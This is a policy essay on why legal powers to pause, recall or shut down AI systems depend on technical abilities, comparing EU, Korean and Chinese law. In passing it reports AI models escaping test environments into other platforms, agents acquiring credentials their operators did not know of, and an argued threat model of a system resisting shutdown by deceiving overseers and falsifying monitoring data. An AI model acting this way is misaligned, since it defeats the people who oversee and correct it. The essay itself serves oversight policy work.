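# Legal authority over AI systems without the technical ability to exercise it

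## The difference between legal power and the ability to use it

Legal authority over an AI system is the right to give binding orders to pause it, restrict what it does, take it off a market or shut it down. Governments, regulators, courts and company boards hold more and more of these powers. Holding them does not guarantee the ability to use them, because the body that gives the order seldom runs the computers involved and often knows less about the system than the company that built it.

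In January 2026 Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexual deepfakes (Ng and Tarigan, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, 2026). Malaysia's communications regulator required safeguards, and it lifted its restriction on 23 January after X, the social network that offers Grok and the company being regulated, confirmed to it that they were in place (Bernama, *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok*, 2026).

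The holder is the body with the legal power to give an order, here the Malaysian regulator. The addressee is the person or company that must carry the order out, here X, which received the demand for safeguards.

### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the legal right to decide, while real authority is effective control over what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses this distinction to explain why bosses so often approve whatever their subordinates propose. Its examples come mostly from companies, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives approve their divisions' plans with little scrutiny. At each level, the people with the right to decide know less than the people below them.

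The two economists built a simple model in which a principal with formal authority and an agent who works for her can carry out one of several projects that look identical at the start. Some projects are bad enough that neither party wants to choose without knowing which is which. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. Both can raise their chances by making more effort. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. She accepts, because αB is better than nothing and an uninformed choice could be much worse. Her expected payoff is therefore EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the disutility of her effort. Although the principal can always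 overrule the agent, the agent gets its way with probability (1 − E)e.

In a hypothetical case, a regulator understands a given AI system 20% of the time and the company that runs it understands it 90% of the time. The regulator's own judgement then settles 20% of cases and the company's settles 72%. In the remaining 8%, neither knows what to do. This is harmless in the model because no project starts, but an AI system already in service keeps running if nobody acts.

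Aghion and Tirole also identified three conditions that shift real authority towards the agent. The first is overload, because a principal with many subordinates has less attention for each. The second is urgency. If the principal can start investigating only once a proposal arrives, and delay is harmful, she checks less thoroughly when she has less time, and skips the check altogether if she trusts the agent enough. The third is having several principals, which can shift authority because each gains less from becoming informed and may leave the work to the others. A small public agency that faces an AI emergency and has powers that overlap with those of other agencies could easily meet all three conditions at once.

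The European Union faced this problem in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On 2 August the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the Act, gained powers to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The power to demand documents is useful, but only once the Office knows there is something to ask about.

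An uninformed principal can sometimes still use her authority. In a variant of the model where one option would do her real damage, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows her evidence that rules that option out. Approval of medicines before release works roughly this way. Refusing protects her only if she can check the evidence and nothing happens while she waits.

The 1997 model assumes that the principal can reverse any decision she wants to, so the only thing she can lack is information. Someone with legal power over an AI system may also lack the means to act. Real authority over the system therefore depends on the order, the system and the deadline. A regulator might be able to enforce an order to suspend a chatbot within a week, but not an order to erase every copy of the underlying model by midnight.

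### What an order has to act on

Different companies often control the parts of an AI service, even though it looks like a single thing to its users. An order to stop the service has to apply to one or more of those parts.

| Part | What it is | Who usually controls it | What acting on it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model | The developer, or anyone with a copy | Deleting the file ends that copy only |
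| Compute | The specialised chips and data centres that run the model | A cloud company or data-centre operator, sometimes the developer | Switching off machines stops everything on them |
| Serving software | The programs that load the weights, pass requests to the model and return its outputs | The developer, or a business that deploys the model | Can stop or limit one model or one function |
| User accounts | The logins and keys through which people and programs reach the service | The company that offers the service | Cuts off chosen users while the model runs on |
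| Copies | Further sets of the weights, in backups or in other hands | Whoever has each one | Each copy needs an act of its own |

Running a trained model to produce outputs, called inference, requires only the weights and enough computers, so control over a model depends largely on who has the weights. Users of a hosted model reach it over a network, while the weights stay on computers that the provider controls or rents. One company may then control most of what the table lists. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them, and the developer's control ends with the download.

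Even a hosted AI system is harder to stop than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. A kill switch is any mechanism prepared in advance to stop a system quickly, whichever part of the system it acts on. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a company can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many machines, so turning off a single machine isn't enough. Companies are instead building layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the AI agents responsible (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and shut down the resources those agents depend on.

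In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) call whoever has technical control at a given level the "intervention owner", and warn that this may not be the developer. They also note that each level offers both narrow and broad interventions. A network operator can block one address or cut many connections, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or shut down entirely. Even after finding the right company, someone with legal power still has to ask it for the right intervention.

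A scenario in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), shows how an order can go to the wrong company. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a leading closed model, trains them further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented space in a data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the modified agent or the machines it runs on. The agent then starts breaking into hospitals and utilities. The developer is the best-known company involved, but it could not carry out an order to stop the agent.

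The table leaves out the accounts that agents hold at other companies' services. In the same scenario, the agent creates new accounts until nobody has a full list of them. Colgan and colleagues report that agents in tests have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators. Cutting off a service's users does not close the accounts that the system holds elsewhere.

### Six abilities

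Using a legal power over an AI system takes up to six abilities, depending on the order.

1. Seeing the system: finding out that it exists, where it runs and what it is doing.
2. Judging it: working out from that information whether it is dangerous enough to justify an order.
3. Aiming the order: choosing an act that stops the harmful activity and as little else as possible.
4. Carrying it out: getting the technical act done before the deadline.
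5. Reaching every copy, including copies that belong to other people or sit in other countries.
6. Verifying compliance: confirming that the system has stopped, or changed, without relying on the addressee's word.

Feldgoise and colleagues say that anyone issuing a shutdown order may have to establish where the incident comes from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to check the result. An earlier list appears in NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), part of a report by the US government's telecommunications agency. It quotes Alex Engler, then writing for the Brookings Institution, on what many agencies lack: the authority to make companies keep data, code and models, the authority to subpoena that material, the legal authority to set rules, and the technical ability to audit the systems. A legislature can grant the legal powers by passing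 a law, but the ability to audit also takes people, tools and time. Without these, an agency can have every legal power Engler mentions and still be unable to make sense of what it receives.

Grok was an easy case by most of these measures. The harm was in the pictures, so nobody needed to look inside the model to see or judge it. The restriction was poorly targeted because it covered the whole application, including harmless uses. Other copies of the model hardly mattered, since the Malaysian regulator wanted to change what one service did in one country. The regulator did rely on the company for verification.

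Other governments have run into different problems. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, but the company could not check nationality at scale, so everyone lost access, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). That September the UK government rejected an emergency power of its own, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available elsewhere or someone developed it there, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

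When an order needs all six abilities, moderate weaknesses in each can greatly reduce its chance of success. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step succeeds 90% of the time and that the steps are independent. The order then has a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance of success. If one step drops to 10% while the others stay at 90%, the chance falls to about 6%. A government in that position could raise it only to 10% by perfecting the other five steps, but to about 30% by bringing the weak step up to 50%.

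Independence is a strong assumption, because real steps will often succeed or fail together. For example, a regulator with good engineers will probably be better at judging, aiming and verifying. Six steps that each have a 90% chance of success can all succeed anywhere between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on how they are correlated. But an order can never succeed more often than its least likely step, so the order with a 10% step succeeds at most 10% of the time.

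Deliberate links between failures are more worrying. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system trying to avoid shutdown would try to cause several failures at once, by deceiving the people in charge, feeding them false monitoring data or compromising the computers that would carry out the order. Success rates from drills with a passive system would then be a poor guide to a real shutdown. More time improves the chance of success, because a holder with a week can retry a failed step, while one with an hour probably can't.

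### Doing the act and making someone else do it

The holder of a legal power can get a technical act done in two ways. It has direct ability if its own staff can carry out the act, for example by entering a data centre and disconnecting the machines. It has compelled ability if it cannot carry out the act itself but can force someone else to do it.

Nearly all the powers now under discussion would work by compelling a company to act. After the Hugging Face incident, two US politicians, Lieu and Moran, wanted the Department of Homeland Security to have the authority to order a private company to shut down a model or tool, the German broadcaster DW reported. The company, not the department, would carry out the shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives, would also require certain entities to "maintain a technical capability" for shutdown,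 much as US law has long required telephone companies to build in the means of wiretapping. This requirement was evidently included because a company ordered to stop a model might not otherwise be able to.

The holder of a legal power can use it by compelling someone else to act, provided that someone is able to perform the act. The holder must also identify that person or company and have jurisdiction over it, which is harder across borders. The compulsion must also work in time. Colgan and colleagues note that a court order could overcome a data-centre operator's refusal to act, but getting one would take time.

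They also distinguish loss of control, where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system, from misuse by a person and from ordinary malfunction. Misuse and malfunction, they write, "have owners who can be ordered to act". In a loss of control, there may be a legal owner who can do nothing.

### The central argument and the main objection to it

The case for treating legal power as insufficient has three premises.

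1. An order changes what people have a duty to do. It does not change the state of any machine.
2. A running system stops only if someone performs a technical act, such as ending a program, revoking a key or cutting the power.
3. If neither the holder nor anyone the holder can compel is able to perform that act before the deadline, the system runs on and the order fails.

So a legal power carries real authority only where direct or compelled ability stands behind it.

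The first premise is hard to dispute. The second has exceptions, since a system can also stop through neglect, as when a bill goes unpaid or a software licence runs out. An engineer could exploit this by building a system that halts unless it receives fresh permission every day, but someone would still have had to take that technical step in advance. In the third premise, "fails" means only that the system does not stop in time. The same order might still support a fine, and fear of the fine might have made the company more careful a year earlier. The argument is therefore strongest for emergencies and for cases where the order's recipient is unwilling or unable to comply. It shows much less about the everyday influence of law on companies that expect to stay in business.

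The main objection is that states routinely compel people to do things without owning the tools. A tax office doesn't run anyone's payroll, but employers deduct the tax because they face penalties if they don't. When a car has faulty brakes, the safety regulator orders a recall and the manufacturer's dealers replace the parts. The state still has real authority in both cases. On this view, an AI regulator needs a clear statute, heavy penalties and a chief executive it can locate, and it can leave the engineering to the company's engineers.

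Of the six abilities, carrying out the order is one that a regulator can largely leave to the company, at least when an identifiable company runs a hosted model. The company can stop the model faster and more cleanly than any ministry could, and giving the regulator its own switch would add a new way for things to go wrong.

The objection is weaker for the other abilities. Tax offices employ auditors, collect records from banks and employers, and can compare those records with what a taxpayer declares. Car regulators can test a brake. Compulsion works in these fields because the authorities can see, judge and verify for themselves. Those are the abilities for which an authority with legal power over AI most often depends on the company it regulates. Without them, it can compel the company to answer but can't check whether the answer is true.

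Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with tax enforcement. Both sides know in advance what counts as cheating on taxes, so more checking produces better behaviour. Their model is for decisions where nobody knows at the outset which option is right. AI cases include both kinds of decision. A ban on sexual deepfakes resembles tax law. Deciding whether an agent that behaved strangely in a test should keep running is closer to choosing among unfamiliar projects, where the less informed party tends to approve whatever the better informed party proposes. The NTIA report also quotes a statement from US enforcement agencies that the inner workings of some automated systems are unclear even to their developers. In those cases, compelling the company to hand over the information achieves nothing, because nobody has it.

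How much this matters depends on how far the company and the state want the same thing, which is the α of the model. A developer whose agent has escaped usually wants it stopped as much as any minister does, and then leaving the decision with the developer does little harm. Their interests diverge when stopping the agent is expensive. Colgan and colleagues put commercial and legal worries first among the reasons a developer might fail to act. If a developer were reluctant for such reasons, the holder of the legal power would be relying on that developer to report what the system is doing, how dangerous it is and whether it has really stopped.

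## What an order to pause, restrict, withdraw, recall or shut down requires

Whether a company has stopped a system depends partly on what the order told it to do. Legislators took most of the terms used in these orders from product safety law, which covers physical goods such as kettles. An engineer who receives an order about an AI model has to work out what those terms mean for a file and the computers that run it.

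### The five orders

1. Pause: stop an activity for a limited time and keep everything needed to resume it.
2. Restrict: let the system run, but limit who can use it, where, or for what.
3. Withdraw: stop supplying the system. People who already have it can keep it.
4. Recall: reach the people who already have the system, and get it back or make it unusable.
5. Shut down: end every running instance that the addressee controls, with no date for a restart.

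Articles 3, 79 and 93 of the EU AI Act contain most of the European law on these orders. Of the five orders, Article 3 defines only withdrawal and recall. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop an AI system that is in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is any measure that aims to disable a system deployers already have, take it out of service, or return it to the provider.

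Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general rulebook for product inspectors, a recall aims only to get a product back from its end users. The AI Act's definition adds taking a system out of service and disabling it, which suits software because people rarely send software back. But it also replaces "end user" with "deployer", which excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Read literally, the definition doesn't mention a hobbyist who runs a model at home.

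Both definitions cover AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots. The Act does not define withdrawing or recalling a model, although the Commission can ask a provider to do either. The Commission would presumably apply the definitions for systems by analogy, but a provider could dispute that.

### Who can give these orders in the European Union

For general-purpose models, the holder is the Commission, acting through its AI Office. Article 93 allows it to request three kinds of measure from a provider:

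- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- mitigation of a systemic risk (a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models), if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern;
- restricting the model's supply on the EU market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

If a provider does not comply with a "request" from the Commission, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition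 law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. A threatened recall could easily end in such commitments too.

Article 93 has no deadline, and neither "pause" nor "shut down" appears in it.

For AI systems, the power to issue these orders usually belongs to a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that removes dangerous toys from sale. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator doesn't do enough, the authority must take provisional measures to ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system on its national market. Those measures count as justified unless the Commission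 or another country's authority objects within three months, or within 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions.

Operators also have a right to be heard before the authority acts, and Regulation 2019/1020 gives them at least 10 working days to respond. If the authority allows the minimum 10 days for the hearing and the maximum 15 for compliance, the process takes 25 working days, or five weeks, after the evaluation ends. In an emergency, the authority can act first and hear the operator afterwards.

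The Article 79 procedure is meant only for high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that breach the transparency rules, according to an explanatory recital of the Act reproduced on the legal site Springlex (2024). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until the requirements for hiring tools apply, a national authority would struggle to use the procedure to recall a bad one.

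The same amendments made the AI Office the only authority for two kinds of AI systems. The first kind is built on a general-purpose model developed by the system's provider or another company in the same corporate group. The second forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first kind has exceptions, including AI used in critical infrastructure, the courts and regulated products. National authorities keep authority over all other systems, including most products that companies build on another company's model.

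Grok would fall into both groups, because xAI makes both the model and the chatbot, and X is a very large platform. From 2 December 2026, the amendments also prohibit providers from offering systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards. If a case like the Malaysian one arose in Europe under that ban, it would go to the AI Office.

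The Office has the full powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, including the corrective actions listed in Regulation 2019/1020, which go as far as "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable". This is the closest thing in these texts to a shutdown order, and it applies to systems, while the Commission's powers over models go no further than recall. The Omnibus also lets the Office charge an operator that ignores a corrective order up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year could be charged up to €5 million a day.

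In exchange, national regulators can act somewhat less quickly. A regulator that suspects a breach in a system under the Office's control can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The Office must also notify the national authority before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a system on that country's market.

### What the addressee has to do

The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples of how a provider can first place a model on the EU market. They include a cloud service, an API (an interface through which other programs send requests to a model), a public repository, a physical copy and a copy on the customer's own infrastructure. For someone trying to stop a model, these fall into three settings.

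| Order | Hosted model | Model installed on customers' machines | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause deployment | The provider stops answering requests and keeps the weights ready | Customers stop the program, or the provider suspends their licences if the software checks them | The provider takes down its download page for a time. Existing copies run on |
| Restrict | The provider blocks a country, a group of users or a function | The provider sends an update, which customers must install | The provider changes its licence or the official version. Users can ignore both |
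| Withdraw | The provider refuses new customers, or arguably all customers | The provider stops selling and delivering copies | The provider removes the weights from its page and asks other sites to do the same |
| Recall | The provider cuts off existing customers | Customers delete or disable their copies, or the provider disables them remotely | No complete act exists. The provider can ask the users it knows of to delete their copies |
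| Shut down | The provider, and any cloud company that also runs the model, ends every instance, including internal ones | Every customer stops the program, or the provider does so remotely | Everyone who runs a copy stops it |

A provider of a hosted model can carry out all five orders, but restricting can be difficult because the provider must know which users to block. In June 2026, Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it responded to an order to block them by cutting off all users.

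The legal meaning of withdrawing a hosted model is less clear than the engineering involved. Making a model available means supplying it "for distribution or use" on the EU market. The provider of a hosted model arguably supplies it again with every answer, whereas a shop supplies a kettle only once. If so, withdrawing the model means cutting off all users, which leaves nothing to recall. On a narrower reading, a withdrawal only closes the service to new customers. For a popular chatbot, the choice of reading could determine whether millions of people lose access. The Commission could avoid the dispute by specifying in its request the technical action it wants.

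Whether a provider can carry out an order on installed models depends largely on what it built before the order came. If the software has to renew its licence over the internet every week, the provider can let the licence lapse. If the customer runs the weights on machines with no outside connection, the provider can only write to the customer and ask it to comply. AI recalls most resemble ordinary ones when the models are installed, because the provider knows who its customers are and has contracts with them.

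### Recalling a file

Recalls work for physical goods because people who return a product no longer have it. Model weights cannot be returned in this sense, since anyone who sends back a file still has a copy. The nearest equivalent is an order to delete the weights. Disabling a model or taking it out of service is technically possible, but with an open-weight model, everyone who has a copy would need to do it.

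A developer can also comply with a recall order without succeeding, because the law defines a recall as any measure *aiming* at the result. A developer that takes down its download page, writes to every user it knows of and publishes a warning has arguably recalled the model, even if thousands of copies are still running. Ordinary product law has the same wording and the same gap, but the gap matters more for AI models because, unlike an unreturned kettle, a single remaining copy of the weights can be duplicated any number of times.

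An incomplete recall could still be worth ordering. Companies that sell products in Europe have reputations and assets to lose, and most would probably stop using a model after an official recall. That would take it out of mainstream products and leave it with people who don't care about the law. This might be enough for a model that gives bad medical advice, but not for one that helps people build weapons.

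The Commission may also be unable to send Article 93 requests to a company that modifies someone else's model, because those requests go only to providers of models. The Commission's threshold for treating such a company as the provider of a new model is a modification that uses a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, Freshfields notes, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations. Adapting a model usually takes far less computing power. The firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, which licensed a leading model and turned it into a hacking agent, would probably stay below the threshold. The Commission could then address only the original developer, which does not control the agent. A national authority could treat the firm as the provider of an AI system, but Article 79 would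 help only if the agent fell into a category its procedure covers.

### Training, deployment and deletion

An order to "pause" can apply to training or to deployment. To pause training, engineers save a checkpoint, which is a snapshot of the partly trained weights, and end the job. They can resume from the checkpoint later, so the main effects are idle chips and lost time. Models already in service keep running, so users notice nothing. A pause in deployment cuts off users but lets the developer keep training a more capable successor. A government therefore needs to pause training if it is worried about what next year's models could do, and deployment if a chatbot is helping fraudsters today.

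*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for a pause in AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. When journalists asked about it, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. That may be true, but restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model would not pause training. The most likely legal route to a training pause is a request for mitigation measures under Article 93. The Commission would first need an evaluation that raised serious concern about a systemic risk, and a half-trained model would be hard to evaluate.

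Stopping a service also differs from deleting a model, because a provider that stops a service still has the weights and can put the model back into service. Deletion prevents this if the provider deletes every backup too. A regulator should usually want the stop first, because deletion destroys evidence. The Omnibus lets the AI Office order operators of the systems it supervises to retain data and documents it needs for its investigation, and an order to destroy the system on the same day could conflict with that order.

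A shutdown order may also achieve little if it names a single version of a model. Harshvardhan Pandit, who researches AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have shut down one model "and are using a different one". The replacement might be a closely related model with the same fault. An order that instead describes the dangerous behaviour is harder to evade, but compliance is also harder to check.

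### Models that are still in testing

Restriction, withdrawal and recall are all defined in terms of a market, but the models behind several of the worst incidents of 2026 were being tested when they broke into other organisations' systems. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models that are being tested. Gori describes the AI Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market".

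The Commission holds that a provider must assess and mitigate systemic risk from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. But Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The two can be reconciled if the duties cover a model's whole life but the Commission can enforce them only once the model is on the market, which would be too late to stop a dangerous pre-release test.

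The exclusion may not apply to every model without outside users. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can count as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. A developer that relies on an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial chatbot might therefore be subject to the rules, while one that only runs security tests on the model might not be.

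Even if the Commission is right about the duties, its strongest measures don't fit a model with no customers, which has no supply to restrict or withdraw and no deployers to recall it from. The Commission would want the developer to end the test or disconnect it from the internet, and would have to ask for that as a mitigation measure. Pandit thinks regulators should clarify which measures they could require, and suggests limits on internet access as one of them.

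### South Korea and China

Under Article 40 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, the science minister can demand documents from an AI business and send officials to its premises. If the investigation confirms a violation, the minister can order the business to take the measures necessary to stop or correct it, which may not include stopping the AI system. A company that failed to tell users they were dealing with AI could comply by adding a notice. It is much less clear whether a company that lacks the required risk-management system for a very large model must switch the model off until it has one. Ignoring the order carries an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible sum for a large developer.

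China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, target the service. Under Article 21, where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or if the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service, which pauses deployment. The Measures specify technical acts in more detail than European law does. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and fix the problem by means such as further training of the model. If users break the law with the service, the provider must warn them, limit their functions, or suspend or end their access.

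Under Article 20, China's internet regulator can act against a service from abroad by notifying the relevant domestic organisations, which then take technical measures against the service. The AI Office has a weaker version of this power over the systems it supervises. Where nothing else would eliminate a serious risk, Regulation 2019/1020 lets an authority demand the removal of content about a product from a website or app and, if that fails, require online intermediaries to restrict access to the site or app. Both powers let the authority compel someone other than the developer, which helps if the developer is on another continent and refuses to cooperate. However, blocking a website only cuts off its visitors, and the model continues to run.

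The Chinese Measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They therefore leave much the same gap as the European rules do when a model escapes from a test. None of these Korean or Chinese provisions mentions a pause in training or the recall of a model.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

At a press briefing on 11 September 2026, a journalist asked the Commission about recent incidents with OpenAI's agents. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He said the Commission could evaluate models, demand mitigation and, "in extreme cases and where necessary", restrict, withdraw or even recall the models. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*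 (Cornelißen, 2026).

The public record up to 14 October 2026 contains no request from the European Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with companies as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and says its formal powers are for cases where talks are not sufficient. In late August, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, mainly ones with which it had no informal contact. The Commission also acknowledged, as Soares reports, that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. By 14 October, the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over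 lab incidents* (2026).

Two and a half months is a short time, and a power can have effects before anyone uses it. Christoph recalls that after the EU's rules for very large online platforms took effect in August 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. The early cases produced no fines in the first year, but platforms that might have treated the rules as a formality began to take them more seriously. The threat of a recall could have a similar effect on providers of hosted models, who could carry one out quickly and would lose their European revenue if they had to. The threat is weaker against a developer whose weights are already on other people's computers, because both sides know that nobody could fully carry out the recall.

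## Access: whether the authority can examine the system

The European Commission can make a provider mitigate a systemic risk only after an official evaluation raises serious concern about the model. Evaluators need access to the model, and how much they get can vary. One regulator may have read a company's safety report, while another has the weights on its own machines. Both could claim to have examined the system, but they would miss very different things.

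### Five grades of access

| What the examiner gets | What it can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the company tested, found and promised | Whether the documents are accurate and complete |
| Query access (sending prompts and reading the answers) | How the model behaves on the prompts tried | Rare failures, and abilities that the model refuses to show |
| Query access with safeguards removed | What the model can do when nothing holds it back | How well the safeguards work in the public service |
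| Weights and internals | How easily further training changes the model, and some of what happens inside it as it answers | What the model has done in real use |
| Logs and staff | What the system did, who noticed and when | What it would do in situations that have not come up yet |

Access to documents takes the fewest resources of any grade of access. An authority can usually tell from them whether a company carried out a risk assessment. It is harder to tell whether the assessment was any good, since the company chose what to test and what to write down.

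Query access lets an examiner check some of the company's claims directly, but only by sampling. If a model does something dangerous in one answer out of every 100,000, the examiner needs about 300,000 random prompts (three divided by the failure rate) for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A popular chatbot answers that many prompts within minutes. The 300,000 figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way during testing.

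Developers usually safeguard hosted models by training them to refuse certain requests and by using separate filters to screen inputs and outputs. When such a system declines to help with a cyberattack, the examiner can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the safeguards blocked the request. The examiner can find out by testing the model without safeguards. Its abilities matter even if the safeguards normally block them, because a thief or a persistent user might get around the safeguards too. The examiner also needs access to the version with safeguards, since only a comparison of the two shows how much the safeguards achieve.

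With the weights, an examiner can train the model further and see how quickly dangerous abilities appear. It can also calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a failure, while someone with only query access has to find them by trial and error. It can record the model's internal activity and look for signs that the model recognises a test, although researchers still interpret these signals imperfectly. But if the examiner keeps its own copy of the weights, this creates a security risk, because anyone who steals that copy has the model.

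After an incident, an examiner needs the system's logs, and usually the engineers who can explain them. Even an examiner who has the weights can't tell from them what the system did.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors with access to a model's weights and internal activity can attack it harder and interpret it more thoroughly. At the time, outside auditors of leading models mostly had only query access. Information about how the company built and deployed the model also helps auditors choose what to test, according to the paper. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, since a clean result from weak access proves little. Because deep access could leak valuable or dangerous files, they proposed legal, physical and technical safeguards, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises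 or through an interface that exposes the internals without releasing the weights.

EU law now allows for nearly all of this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which fills in the details of the AI Act's evaluation power, lets the European Commission demand access to a model's interface, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs, and to have every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's activity, which is sensible because a provider that saw the test prompts could train its model to pass the tests.

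The regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A provider could use that phrase to resist a demand for the weights if it thinks prompting the model would be enough.

The Act is weakest on access to staff. Its two main articles on examining models, 91 and 92, don't mention interviewing employees or entering offices, whereas South Korea's science minister can send officials to an AI company's premises. The AI Office does have a whistleblower tool, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but it helps only if somebody comes forward.

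### From a question to an evaluation

Articles 91 and 92 give the Commission a sequence of steps.

1. The AI Office may start with a structured dialogue. This is optional, and before a request for access it can cover the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the provider has to keep, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
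3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It needs one of two grounds. Either the information from step 2 is not enough to assess compliance, or the Office wants to investigate the systemic risks of one of the most capable models, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.
4. The Commission then requests access, through an interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Its decision must specify the means and the deadline, and it can set a minimum speed for the connection.
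5. The Office carries out the evaluation, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do it. When it judges their independence, the Commission has to consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

The systemic-risk ground does not depend on a failed information request, so in an urgent case the Office could skip the second step, but it would still have to consult the Board. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March, so an emergency in January would presumably mean consulting it in writing. The articles don't set deadlines for any of the steps. The Commission sets them, and a provider can ask for more time.

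Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that refuses access or gives misleading information as much as one that ignores a request to recall a model. Before imposing the fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

At the end of this process, the Commission has money but still hasn't seen the model. A very rich company with something serious to hide might rather pay than give access. Most companies probably wouldn't, since a refusal would look terrible and the Commission could ask again.

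The implementing regulation gives the Commission a stronger power. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, and it only needs a *prima facie* finding that the provider has broken the Act. Refusing access is arguably a breach, so where the risk is serious enough, the Commission could keep the model off the European market until the provider gives the Commission's evaluators access. This is close to the variant of Aghion and Tirole's model in which the principal approves nothing until the agent provides evidence. But the threat would have little effect on a company that isn't trying to sell the model in Europe.

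### The wait for Mythos

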